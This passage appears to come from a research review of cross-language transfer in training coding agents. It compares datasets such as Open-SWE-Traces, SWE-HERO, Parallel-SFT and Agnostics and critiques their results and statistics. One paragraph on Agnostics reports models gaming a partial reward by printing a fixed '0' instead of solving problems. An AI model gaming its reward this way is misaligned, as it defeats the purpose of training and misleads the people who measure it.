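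The training sets also have to match in how many repositories they cover and which teacher model produced them. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Python agents on sets of 500 trajectories and got better results when the trajectories came from 500 repositories than when they came from 7. They also found that successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made the student worse. The teacher often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns, so the student learned to write reasoning without calling any tools. The same trajectories worked once the team merged those turns. If the Python and Rust sets came from different teachers, an effect like this could look like a difference between languages.

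With 300 test tasks and success rates near 50%, the difference between two copies' success rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if their results are independent. The standard error should be smaller here because the copies attempt the same tasks. Scores can also vary between training runs of the same copy, so each copy needs several runs.

### Open-SWE-Traces

Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA published the largest comparison of this kind in June 2026. Their dataset, Open-SWE-Traces, has 207,489 trajectories from two teacher models working on SWE-rebench V2 tasks in OpenHands and SWE-agent. MiniMax M2.5 wrote out its reasoning before acting ("thinking"), and Qwen3.5-122B did not.

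The trajectories include 48,179 in Python, 46,834 in Go, 36,897 in TypeScript, 29,360 in JavaScript, 21,735 in Rust, 13,176 in Java and 10,323 in PHP. C and C++ together have fewer than 1,000.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B separately on the whole set, the Python part, and only the trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Each trained model can run with or without thinking.

| Resolution rate (%) | Verified (Python), no thinking | Verified (Python), thinking | Multilingual, no thinking | Multilingual, thinking |
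|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0 | – | 33.5 | – |
| Python only | 58.6 | 54.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| All nine languages | 59.8 | 58.1 | 57.1 | 47.6 |
| Nine languages, successes only | 57.7 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 40.5 |

Without thinking, Python-only training delivered

$$\frac{43.1-33.5}{57.1-33.5} \approx 41\%$$

of the full set's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual. It added 9.6 points there and 8.6 points in Python, so what the model learned was about as useful in other languages as in Python. Adding the other eight languages then brought another 14.0 points on Multilingual but only 1.2 in Python. The paper's main results put the full model slightly higher on Verified, which would make the benefit in Python 3 to 4 points, still within the range of chance.

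With thinking, the Python-only model scored about 5 points higher in Python than the base model without thinking, but no higher on Multilingual. So 41% is not a general rate of transfer, even for this one model. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that models need more training before their reasoning helps.

The 33.5% base score may not be fully comparable either. Ahmad and colleagues compare it with scores from MSWE-agent, but they measured the base model's Verified score in MOpenHands. If the 33.5% also came from MOpenHands, the change of scaffold accounts for part of both gains.

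### More languages or more data?

The biggest problem is that the full set is 4.3 times as large as the Python part. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a team adds other languages to its Python data, but not what would happen if the team replaced some of that data with other languages.

Training on only the successful trajectories gives a rough idea of how much dataset size matters. The paper reports 65,244 of them, about a third more than the Python-only set, although its stated pass rate of 40.6% would mean about 84,000. The model trained on them beat the Python-only model on Multilingual by 6.5 points without thinking and 7.3 with it, and the two were about level in Python. With the sizes closer together, the mixed set's advantage is about half as large. The comparison is weak, however, because the Python-only set also includes failures and 6.5 points is only about 1.6 standard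 errors.

More Python data can also raise scores in other languages. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B entirely on Python. With about 13,000 trajectories from working environments, it scored 55.7% on Verified and 30.8% on Multilingual. First training it on 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could read and edit files but not run the project's code raised the final scores to 62.2% and 44.1%. The extra Python data added 13.3 points in other languages, about twice the 6.5-point gain in Python.

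So the pattern in Open-SWE-Traces, a large gain outside Python and a small one in Python, can appear without any training in other languages. SWE-HERO gained its 13.3 points with 24 times as much data. If each doubling of the data adds the same number of points, 4.3 times as much data would add about 6 points, a little under half of the 14 in Open-SWE-Traces. This estimate is crude and comes from a different base model, but it roughly agrees with the one from the successes-only run.

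Training on a small amount of Python data may transfer poorly to other languages. The SWE-smith team trained a model on about 5,000 Python trajectories and called its Multilingual result "clearly subpar". *SWE-Bench++* later added between 145 and 800 trajectories to a SWE-smith baseline and tested the models on Multilingual. Its largest run also doubled the baseline data, so both the amount of data and the mix changed.

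Ahmad and colleagues could learn more from their existing models by publishing results for each language. Open-SWE-Traces has no Ruby, but SWE-bench Multilingual has 44 Ruby tasks. If training on all of Open-SWE-Traces helped as much in Ruby as in Go, practice in the particular language probably isn't the main reason for the gain.

### Scale-SWE-Agent, a Python-only rival

The same paper also reports a contrary result. Ahmad and colleagues tested Scale-SWE-Agent, another team's model trained on about 71,000 Python trajectories, and it scored 45.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Their own model, trained from the same base (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct) on the non-thinking trajectories in all nine languages, scored 44.9% in MSWE-agent and 46.5% in MOpenHands. Taken at face value, training in eight more languages brought no advantage.

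However, the two models differ in much more than their languages:

- **Amount of data.** The multilingual model had about 100,000 trajectories. The paper says 24,000 from 4,500 pull requests, but those figures match only the Python part.
- **Variety of tasks.** Scale-SWE-Agent's data came from about 25,000 Python pull requests. The multilingual model's came from about 20,000 across all nine languages.
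- **Source of the trajectories.** Each team generated and filtered its own, probably with different teachers.
- **Scaffold.** The multilingual model trained on trajectories from two scaffolds, while Scale-SWE-Agent's published score comes from OpenHands alone.
- **Strength in Python.** Scale-SWE-Agent scored 59.2% on Verified, compared with 53.2% and 56.0% for the multilingual model, so it may simply be a better agent overall.

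The paper also has no Multilingual score for the untrained base model, so readers can't tell how much either kind of training raised the score. The results suggest that a large and varied Python set can make up for a lack of other languages, at least on small bug fixes.

Scale-SWE-Agent failed on most tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and Ahmad and colleagues could not get a meaningful score for it. Their multilingual model resolved 32.2%. This is weak evidence about language, because some of the Pro tasks are in Python. They also could not get MOpenHands to work with Pro and reported only MSWE-agent results, so Scale-SWE-Agent, which was trained with OpenHands, may have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Its results on the Python tasks alone would help show whether the language or the tools caused the failures.

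### The closest match to the design

Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, did keep the number of trajectories equal when comparing multilingual with Python-only training. They fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to find the files that a fix would have to change, but not to write the fix. They trained one version of each model on about 13,500 trajectories, a third in Python and the rest in seven other languages, and another version on the same number of Python trajectories, with the same teacher and scaffold.

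Both versions then looked for the right files across 300 tasks in C, C++, Java, Go, Rust, JavaScript and TypeScript. Their F1 score is high only if they name most of the right files and few wrong ones.

The team repeated the experiment with two search tools. The standard `grep` command finds exact text patterns, while `colgrep` looks for code that matches the meaning of a description in ordinary English. With `grep`, training only on Python lowered the score by 14.9 points on average, from about 25 to about 11. With `colgrep`, it lowered the score by only 2.1 points, from about 41 to about 39. All three models showed the same pattern.

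For the largest model, Python training delivered about a quarter of the gain with `grep` and 80–90% with `colgrep`, so how well it transfers depends a lot on the agent's tools. These shares are rough estimates from the published scores, using the mixed set in place of a single target language.

Lasbordes and colleagues explain that an agent using `grep` has to guess the names and syntax in the code. In the duration library, searching for `def parse` finds the Python function but not the Go one, which begins with `func Parse`. An agent that can ask for "code that converts a text duration to seconds" doesn't need to know the function's name or the language's syntax.

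These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one would have learned how a Go function begins. Finding the right file is also only the first step of a fix. For a large agent, the penalty could be much smaller when searching and larger when building and testing, which this experiment doesn't cover.

### Reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have compared different language mixes for reinforcement learning on repository tasks with equal budgets. The closest is *Parallel-SFT* (2026), but it varies the languages in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and uses short programs.

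In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier training stages help an agent in other languages. They further trained a 72-billion-parameter model on GitHub issues and code changes, taught it to reason about bugs, and then applied reinforcement learning with problems from two Python collections. These stages trained the model on separate steps, such as finding the file and writing the edit, rather than on working as an agent.

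The team turned the model from each stage into an agent by fine-tuning it on Python trajectories from SWE-smith, using anywhere from a single training step to 5,016 trajectories. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the models from the last two stages did better than the original model when fine-tuned on few trajectories. With more trajectories, the original model and the first-stage model came closer to them.

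Practice on separate steps in Python therefore seems to give an agent a head start in other languages, but ordinary agent training can provide much of the same benefit. The experiment varies the earlier training and keeps the number of agent trajectories fixed, so it can't show whether a multilingual set would have worked better.

Other projects have trained on a single mix of languages, without a Python-only run for comparison. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) used reinforcement learning on 640 tasks: 352 in Python, 38 in Java, and 50 each in C/C++, JavaScript/TypeScript, PHP, Go and Rust. A second run on 640 Python tasks, also with 16 attempts at each, would provide that comparison. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that scores on Multilingual rose during training on multilingual data, and argues that such data is essential. But the rise doesn't show this, because scores might have risen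 just as much with Python-only training.

Equal budgets are harder to define in reinforcement learning, because a method such as GRPO learns nothing from a task when all the attempts pass or all fail. For *G* attempts that each succeed with probability *q*, this happens with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts per task and succeeds 30% of the time in Python but 5% of the time in Rust. About 94% of the Python tasks would have a mix of successes and failures, which makes them useful for training, but only 34% of the Rust tasks would. Training on Python could look better in a comparison with equal numbers of tasks just because the Rust tasks were too hard to learn from. Researchers should report how many tasks had mixed results in each language, and ideally match the languages on that number as well.

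### Skills that carry over

Much of an agent's work looks the same in every language. Xie and colleagues sorted the steps in successful Python trajectories and found that about 70% were reasoning, exploring the repository or writing the change. The agents explored mostly with `grep`, `find`, `cd` and `ls`, which work in any repository. However, an agent may not know what to search for in an unfamiliar language.

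An agent can learn many of these skills without running a project. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 trajectories in which the teacher only had to find a function and write a comment in the right place. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 12.8%, compared with 10.6% after training on 491 bug-fixing trajectories. Training on their full dataset also reduced the share of trajectories in which the model got stuck in a loop, from 40% to 2%. These results show that skills carry over between kinds of task, but all the tests were in Python, so they don't show whether skills carry over to other languages.

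XRepoSkill, from September 2026, tests other languages, but it gives the model written advice instead of training it. Guo and colleagues took public trajectories from 12 Python repositories and compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue. They turned the differences into rules and kept a rule only if the same behavior appeared in at least two repositories. For each new issue, the model picks up to three of the 36 resulting rules and receives them along with the task.

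Averaged over three models, the rules raised the resolution rate from 47.8% to 53.8% on a sample of SWE-bench Pro and from 33.9% to 44.2% on DeepSWE. The breakdown by language compares XRepoSkill only with two rival methods, STAIR and Trace2Skill, which learned from the same Python trajectories:

| XRepoSkill's lead on SWE-bench Pro (points) | Tasks | Over STAIR | Over Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
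| Python | 69 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Go | 73 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| JavaScript | 52 | +6.4 | +4.5 |

On DeepSWE, XRepoSkill tied with Trace2Skill in Python, and its whole 5-point lead came from Go, TypeScript and Rust. Removing advice that worked in only one repository probably made the remaining rules more useful in other languages. But the leads are small, with the 4.1 points in Go amounting to 9 more successes in 219 attempts. They also don't show how much the rules helped in Go compared with no rules.

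The rules that models chose most often aren't specific to Python. Models chose "reproduce the reported failure before touching source" in 58% of cases. In 40%, they chose a rule about listing the callers and tests of shared code before changing it. When a model chose the first rule, its resolution rate was 7.3 points higher than without any rules, but the model usually received other rules too, and those may account for part of the increase.

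A trajectory from Kimi-Dev shows the same habit. In SymPy, a class had accidentally stopped declaring `__slots__`, so instances of its subclasses gained an attribute they shouldn't have. The agent wrote a short script to reproduce the problem, edited the code and ran the script again. The problem was still there, so the agent wrote a second script to list every parent class, found the one without `__slots__` and fixed it.

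Reproducing the bug and checking the fix would help in any language, but the second script relies on Python's ability to inspect classes as a program runs. Rust has no direct equivalent, and even the first script would need a small Cargo project to call the library.

The habit of checking one's work can also carry over to very different tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks to raise a large open model's score on DeepSWE from 31.0% to 43.4%. In one later test, the model had to build a decompressor without a working program to compare it with. The trained model first wrote a compressor, so it could compress data and check that the decompressor restored it. Its training had included no compressor tasks. Mehta and colleagues did not compare training on different mixes of programming languages,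 so the result is stronger evidence that habits transfer than that Python training does.

### Skills that don't carry over as well

The best evidence of a weakness comes from Ludwig and colleagues, who tested four models with and without the ability to run code. The table shows how many points each model gained from running code.

| Model | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on SWE-bench Multilingual |
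|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10.7 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, the teacher | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| SWE-HERO-32B, fine-tuned only on Python | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The first three models gained about as much in other languages as in Python, or more. SWE-HERO gained less than half as much in other languages as in Python. It may have learned to read and edit unfamiliar code but not to build it, run its tests and learn from the output. These estimates are uncertain by a few points. Nearly all of SWE-HERO's training trajectories also came from a teacher that couldn't run the project, which helps explain why its gain in Python is small too. Training a multilingual version of SWE-HERO would show whether practice in other languages increases its gains in them.

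Trajectories from *Kozuchi Agent* show a similar split between Python and Java, although the agent had no special training for either language. The share of its messages in each phase differed by at most 5 percentage points between the two languages, though some of that similarity is built in because its scaffold prescribes the phases. The failures differed, however. Besides the quarter of Java failures in which the tests returned no results, another 6% had an abnormal pattern of test results, which never happened in Python.

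Experience building projects can even mislead an agent. *EnvPilot* (2026) has an agent reuse what it learned from earlier setups. This gave the best overall results on two multilingual benchmarks, but not the best results for C/C++ or in some JavaScript and TypeScript settings. The paper attributes this to the variety of build tools and to negative transfer, in which experience from one project makes the agent worse at another.

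There is less evidence about idioms, the customary ways of writing code in a language. A Python-trained agent might write Go code that handles errors in an unusual way, but the code would still pass the hidden tests if it behaved correctly. FrontierCode also grades whether a patch is good enough to merge, so its results by language could help measure this.

### Changing the scaffold or the language

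Ahmad and colleagues also trained models on trajectories from one scaffold and tested them in the other, which allows a comparison between changing the scaffold and changing the programming language. The table shows the points lost, without and with thinking.

| Change | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Train in MOpenHands, test in MSWE-agent | 1.0 and 2.1 | 3.3 and 4.6 |
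| Train in MSWE-agent, test in MOpenHands | 4.2 and 2.9 | 1.4 and 0.7 |
| Train only on Python instead of nine languages | 1.2 and 3.2 | 14.0 and 14.4 |

Changing the scaffold lowered scores by 2.5 points on average and by at most 4.6. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that switching to MSWE-agent causes the larger drop on both benchmarks, but their own figures show the opposite on Verified.

On Multilingual, leaving out the other languages lowered the score at least three times as much as changing the scaffold did. But training only on Python also removed more than three quarters of the training data, while the scaffold test left the data unchanged. The successes-only run, whose training set is closer in size, suggests that leaving out the other languages lowers the score by about 7 points. That is still a larger drop than any scaffold change in the table caused, though the difference could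 be due to chance.

Both of these scaffolds give the agent a command line and a file editor, so the scaffold penalty might be larger between less similar ones. Scale-SWE-Agent's failure on SWE-bench Pro may be an example. But Mehta and colleagues trained their model in a loop that offered only a command line, and the model also improved in two scaffolds it had never used in training.

A team that moves a Python-trained agent to Rust often also changes the scaffold, because the original supports only Python. The team should first run the agent with the new scaffold on the old Python tasks. If the agent's score drops, the scaffold is the cause, and the team can fix it before spending money on Rust environments.

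## Measuring transfer on the same problem in several languages

Short programming problems, unlike repository tasks, are easy to keep the same in every language. For example, a program might have to read a duration such as "1m30s" and print it in seconds, as 90. A judge can run a Python, Rust or Lua solution on the same inputs and check its output. A difference in scores then can't come from harder problems in one language.

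Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, set recent contest problems in 12 languages this way. Some of the original problems asked for a Python function, so the team converted them into programs that read input and print output. These are four of the 24 models they tested on problems from February to May 2025:

| Problems solved on the first attempt (%) | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust |
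|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 23.9 | 24.7 |

The Nemotron model solves more than twice as many Python problems as Qwen2.5-Coder but only about a ninth as many Rust problems. It solves most of the same problems in Python, so their difficulty can't explain its low Rust score. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the score to a lack of multi-language training. That is plausible, but these models differ in much more than their training languages.

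The conditions aren't perfectly equal either. Every program gets six seconds per test, which is harsher on slow languages, and reading input takes more care in some languages than in others. A model may also answer in the wrong language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models often switch to Python despite explicit instructions to use another language.

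### Reinforcement learning in one language, tests in another

*Parallel-SFT*, from Meta and MIT, measures how well reinforcement learning in one programming language transfers to others. It defines zero-shot cross-language transfer as training a model on a task in a source language and testing it on the same task in a target language. The transfer is "zero-shot" because the model gets no training on the task in the target language, although its pretraining usually included plenty of code in that language.

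The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,617 contest problems and tested it on 377 others in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the target language steadily raised the score. Training in one of ten other languages brought little improvement on average and sometimes made the model worse. There was clearly no general benefit, though the average could hide one or two languages that helped.

*Parallel-SFT* suggests that models rarely see the same program in two programming languages. English and French texts often cover the same events, and some are translations of each other. But a code file normally contains one language, and people use different languages for different jobs, so few Python training scripts have a Ruby equivalent. A model may therefore never learn that two pieces of code in different languages do the same thing.

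### Fine-tuning on the same programs in eight languages

To supply the missing versions in other languages, the team used a larger model to translate Python solutions to 3,111 problems and kept only translations that passed the tests. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the base Llama model on one of three sets of 142,000 solutions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals.

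| Fine-tuning set | Problems seen in each language | Solutions per problem in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Source language only | 3,111 | about 46 |
| Eight languages, same problems | 3,111 | about 6 |
| Eight languages, different problems | about 389 | about 46 |

The eight languages were Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. None of the sets included Go, PHP or Ruby. After fine-tuning, each model went through reinforcement learning in C++ or Python, either on code generation (writing a program that solves a problem) or on code validation (judging whether a given program correctly solves a given problem).

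The paper reports the transfer results as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them. When the models learned code generation in C++, fine-tuning on eight languages gave better results in Go, PHP and Ruby than fine-tuning on C++ alone, and using the same problems in all eight was best throughout training. Validation results were broadly similar. When the source was Python and the target was one of the eight languages, the model fine-tuned on the same problems in all eight beat models trained directly in the target.

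The better transfer did not measurably reduce performance in Python, the source language. After reinforcement learning in Python, the model fine-tuned on shared problems solved 12.36% of the Python test problems, and the model fine-tuned on different problems solved 12.47%. The reported 95% intervals, about 1.2 points either way, match a calculation that treats all eight attempts at each problem as independent. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty about performance on new problems could be almost three times as large.

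The comparison is also flawed because, as the table shows, the model fine-tuned on shared problems was trained on eight times as many problems in each language as the one fine-tuned on different problems. It may have done better because it learned each language from more varied programs, rather than because it could match equivalent programs across languages. Fine-tuning a model on a third eight-language set, with 3,111 different problems in each language, would separate these explanations.

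Validation is the more useful of the two tasks for thinking about repositories. In code generation, a team that wants a model to write Go can ask for Go and run the result, so it doesn't need transfer. Validation needs existing programs in the target language, and these can be scarce. After right and wrong answers were balanced, there were 1,502 test examples in Go and 992 in PHP, compared with about 75,000 in Java. Repository training has the same difficulty, because changing the prompt doesn't turn a bug in Django into a bug in a Rust project.

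### Shared representations inside the model

The proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning on equivalent programs makes the model represent code by what it does instead of how it looks. Each layer of a model represents text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If equivalent Go and PHP programs have similar vectors, what the model learns about one is more likely to apply to the other.

*Parallel-SFT* tests this on 312 programs translated into Go, PHP and Ruby. One measure is how often a program's vector is closer to its own translation than to any other program. The other is the similarity between translations minus the similarity between unrelated programs:

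$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{Go}}, \mathbf{r}_i^{\text{PHP}}) - \mathbb{E}_{j \ne i}\left[\cos(\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{Go}}, \mathbf{r}_j^{\text{PHP}})\right]$$

The subtraction matters because a model may give all code similar vectors. On both measures, the model fine-tuned on one language did worst and the model fine-tuned on shared problems did best, with the highest values in the middle layers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since better alignment and better transfer could both come from more varied fine-tuning data. The translation prompt also included an instruction to keep the style of the original Python, so a program and its translation may share variable names and comments that make them easy to match.

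Experiments that change a model's internal state are stronger evidence. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, recorded the state *Z* that a model forms after reading a request, such as "sum the digits" in Java. To change the function from *f* to *f*\*, they took the average difference between the two states in languages other than the target language λ:

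$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\lambda' \neq \lambda}\left[Z(f^*, \lambda') - Z(f, \lambda')\right]$$

They added this to the state for the original request and blocked the model's further access to the description. The model then usually wrote a correct program for the new function in the original language. They could also change the language alone, or set both at once. This worked in two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B, but not in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. The tests cover only four simple functions, and the team chose the models that were best at holding a task in memory, so the result shows that the method can work but is weaker evidence that it typically does.

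In the same paper, Christensen and colleagues ran a small test of learning. They fine-tuned models on a single invented algorithm in Python, and the models could then write it in several other languages, though not reliably.

Other evidence on shared representations is less direct. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that two models use some of the same neurons for equivalent Python and Rust constructs, such as `def` and `fn`, but to different degrees. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that both English and other programming languages contribute to how a model represents code.

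Python doesn't seem to be the center of this shared space. In Qwen2.5-Coder, Diera and colleagues found a correlation as high as 0.96 between the length of a language's programs and their apparent similarity to English, so comparisons that ignore length can mislead. After they controlled for length, no language was central to all the others. Python and Ruby were the best bridges from English descriptions to code, but many languages worked about equally well as bridges between two others. Python training may therefore help a model understand requests more than it helps the model write Go.

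### One judge for any language

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used the input-and-output design to train models in languages with little public code. Adding a language takes only a short configuration file. One for Ruby could look like this:

```yaml
prompt: Write the program in Ruby 3.
install: apt-get install -y ruby
filename: solution.rb
execute: ruby solution.rb
```

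The model makes 32 attempts at each of 5,369 contest problems. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its output is right on every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares the attempts. Another version of the reward gave 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer. Models trained with it learned to print a fixed "0", and the share of held-out problems solved in Lua dropped from 24.8% to between 13% and 16%.

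With the strict reward, Qwen 3 4B improved a great deal on 499 separate problems. Each figure in the second row comes from a different copy of the model, trained only in the language that figure is for.

| Problems solved (%) | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After training | 23 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

Only 0.09% of the untrained model's attempts at the Fortran training problems were correct, but that was enough for it to start learning. Fine-tuning the same model on Claude Sonnet 4's Fortran solutions raised its score to only 3%.

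The models seem to have learned mostly the language itself. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used a model to label the bugs in OCaml programs written before and after training. Syntax errors fell from 55% of programs to 35%, and misuse of built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because simpler mistakes had been hiding them. Knowing OCaml's syntax doesn't help a model write Julia, which may be why such gains don't transfer between languages even if the model represents algorithms in a way that is shared across them.

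### When training in one language harms another

The team also tested the trained models in the other languages. The results for Qwen 3 4B are:

| Problems solved (%) | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trained in Lua | 33.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Trained in Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| Trained in R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

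Lua training more than doubled the model's score in Lua but cut its score in Julia by a third and in R by more than two thirds. Using the share of the possible gain from the previous section, transfer from Lua to Julia is

$$\tau = \frac{6.55-10}{22-10} \approx -0.29$$

A negative value means that training in one language lowered the model's score in another. All six scores for Lua, Julia and R fell when the model trained in one of the other two. They also fell for Qwen 3 8B, by 1 to 3 points.

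The claim by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues that their training does not lower performance in other languages is wrong for Qwen 3, the model with the paper's headline results. It is fair for Python, where the largest drop was under 3 points, and for the other three models they tested. Of the 18 comparable scores for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Phi 4 Mini and SmolLM3, 15 rose and the other three fell by less than half a point. For DeepSeek Coder, transfer from Lua to Julia was about 0.88, meaning that training on Lua improved Julia scores almost as much as training on Julia did.

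Lua models trained with identical settings scored from 19.9% to 23.0% in Lua, so drops of a point or two elsewhere may be noise. The drop in R from 10% to 3% is too large to be noise, since the standard error is at most about 1.5 points, but it could still partly reflect a change in how the team ran the tests. The untrained Qwen scores in Lua, Julia and R are all whole numbers, while most of the cross-language scores have decimals, so the two sets may come from separate runs.

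If the drop is real, it may come from how the programs read input rather than from a weaker ability to solve problems. R has several ways of reading input, and only one works regardless of how the program is run. A model that learned a different one from Lua could fail every test even with a correct algorithm. Labelling the bugs in these R programs, as the team did for OCaml, would show whether this happened.

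In an example from *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a model asked to sum the digits of a number in Julia wrote a valid program that failed all four tests. The paper attributes failures like this to Python habits, such as writing whole-number division the way Python does. To find the number of whole minutes in 90 seconds, a Python programmer writes `90 // 60` and gets 1. The same expression is valid in Julia but produces the fraction 3/2. Similar syntax can therefore be more dangerous than unfamiliar syntax, because the compiler doesn't catch the mistake.

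The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes extending reinforcement learning on single-turn problems to several languages so that the model would not overfit to one.

### Which languages help which

Pretraining experiments give the most complete evidence on transfer between individual pairs of languages. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on every pair of seven languages. For each target language, they compared a model trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of that language with one trained once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. They measured how well each model predicted new code in the target language.

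Adding Python helped all six other languages. Python itself got slightly worse when mixed with any language except Java. Related languages, such as JavaScript and TypeScript, often helped each other. Adding C# reduced the prediction error on Java by about 20%, the largest gain for any pair.

The gains for Java may be overstated. Java gained much more than any other target language from nearly every partner, but all those gains are measured against the same Java-only run, so they are all too large if that run went badly. The paper's table and text also disagree on some of the reported errors, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size. The single-language model trained on the same code twice, so part of every gain may come from seeing new text rather than from the second language.

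Yang and colleagues also tried placing Python programs next to their translations in the pretraining data. This improved translation even between languages that were never paired in the data, such as Java and Go. Its effect on writing new programs was mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the score for Java rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, but Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2% and C# from 37.3% to 32.9%. The average over five languages rose by 1.3 points, but the average over the four other than Java fell by 2.8.

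Similarity between languages only partly predicts which source language transfers best. In *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2026), where models add logging to existing code, TypeScript was the best source for JavaScript, as their similarity would suggest, but Java and Python were each other's best source. Where a log message belongs depends on branches and error handling, which may matter more for this task than syntax.

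### From short problems to repositories

These studies are a good reason for anyone training a repository agent not to assume that a gain in one language will appear in another, or even that performance in the others won't fall. A few hundred matched problems are an easy way to check for such drops after each training run, since they need no repository environments.

Contest problems are a poor way to predict how much repository training will transfer to other languages. A contest program starts from an empty file, and the judge has already installed the compiler. The model never has to build a project or follow the conventions of someone else's code, so an agent could show perfect transfer on contest problems and still fail on most C++ repositories.

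Repository agents can also see which tests fail and correct their code. The models in *Parallel-SFT* and *Agnostics* wrote each program without running it, so a single mistake about division or input was enough to fail the problem. In the contest experiment by Wu, Anderson and Guha, where agents could run the tests, most models did about equally well in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml.

Training on long tool use also gives an agent more to transfer, because it teaches habits that help in any repository, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. Contest training includes none of these habits, which may be why reinforcement learning on contest problems mostly didn't raise scores in other languages, while training only on Python repositories often did. *Scrouting* (2026) trained a model to find the files relevant to an issue, and the model scored higher in six languages it had never trained on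 (an F1 of 0.63) than in three it had (0.46). The paper warns against attributing this to training, because JavaScript and TypeScript projects may be harder to search.

The reinforcement learning results also call for caution because they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that answered without extended reasoning. The larger GPT-OSS-120B already does about equally well in Python, Go and Rust on matched problems, so transfer has a much smaller gap to close. That result doesn't show whether the model would do equally well on repository tasks in the three languages. Testing one model on both kinds of task, before and after training in a single language, would show whether transfer on short problems predicts transfer on repositories.

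## Choosing the mix of languages to train on

A team with a fixed budget for environments has to choose languages without good measurements of transfer between them. For the price of one C++ environment, the team could buy several in Python, which might also improve the agent's C++. Developers have published some of their choices but have rarely explained them.

### What developers say they trained on

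Multi-SWE-RL, ByteDance's training set, has 4,723 tasks from 76 repositories in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. It contains no Python, so a team would normally add it to an existing Python set. According to *Multi-SWE-bench*, the benchmark's 1,632 human-checked tasks took about a year to produce. To expand the training set faster, ByteDance invited outside developers to contribute tasks.

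The Qwen team at Alibaba has published the fullest breakdown by language. For *SWE-Universe*, an agent built 807,693 environments from GitHub pull requests dating from 2021 to 2025. The last column comes from a separate test of the agent on about 40 pull requests per group.

| Language | Environments | Share (%) | Repositories | Successful builds in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 202,302 | 25.0 | 13,098 | 85.4 |
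| JavaScript and TypeScript | 175,660 | 21.7 | 11,604 | 84.6 |
| Go | 121,062 | 15.0 | 5,554 | 80.5 |
| Java | 86,105 | 10.7 | 4,700 | 82.5 |
| Rust | 74,180 | 9.2 | 4,445 | 83.3 |
| C and C++ | 37,228 | 4.6 | 3,405 | 57.5 |
| C# | 24,387 | 3.0 | 1,929 | 70.0 |
| Others | 86,769 | 10.7 | 8,225 | 83.7 |

SWE-rebench V2 has a similar share of Python, at 21.6%. In both sets, the shares mostly reflect which projects have suitable pull requests and can be built successfully. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training works better with a quarter of the environments in Python than with half.

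Other developers give a total and a number of languages, but no split:

- *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives about 800,000 tasks in "over nine" languages, made by adding bugs to working code. The total is very close to the one in *SWE-Universe*, from the same lab, but that set consists of real pull requests.
- MiniMax gives more than 200,000 environments in over ten languages for M2.5. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) repeats the total from the company's announcement.
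- *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, gives 90,000 coding-agent tasks and says its setup pipeline succeeds 70% of the time across eight languages.
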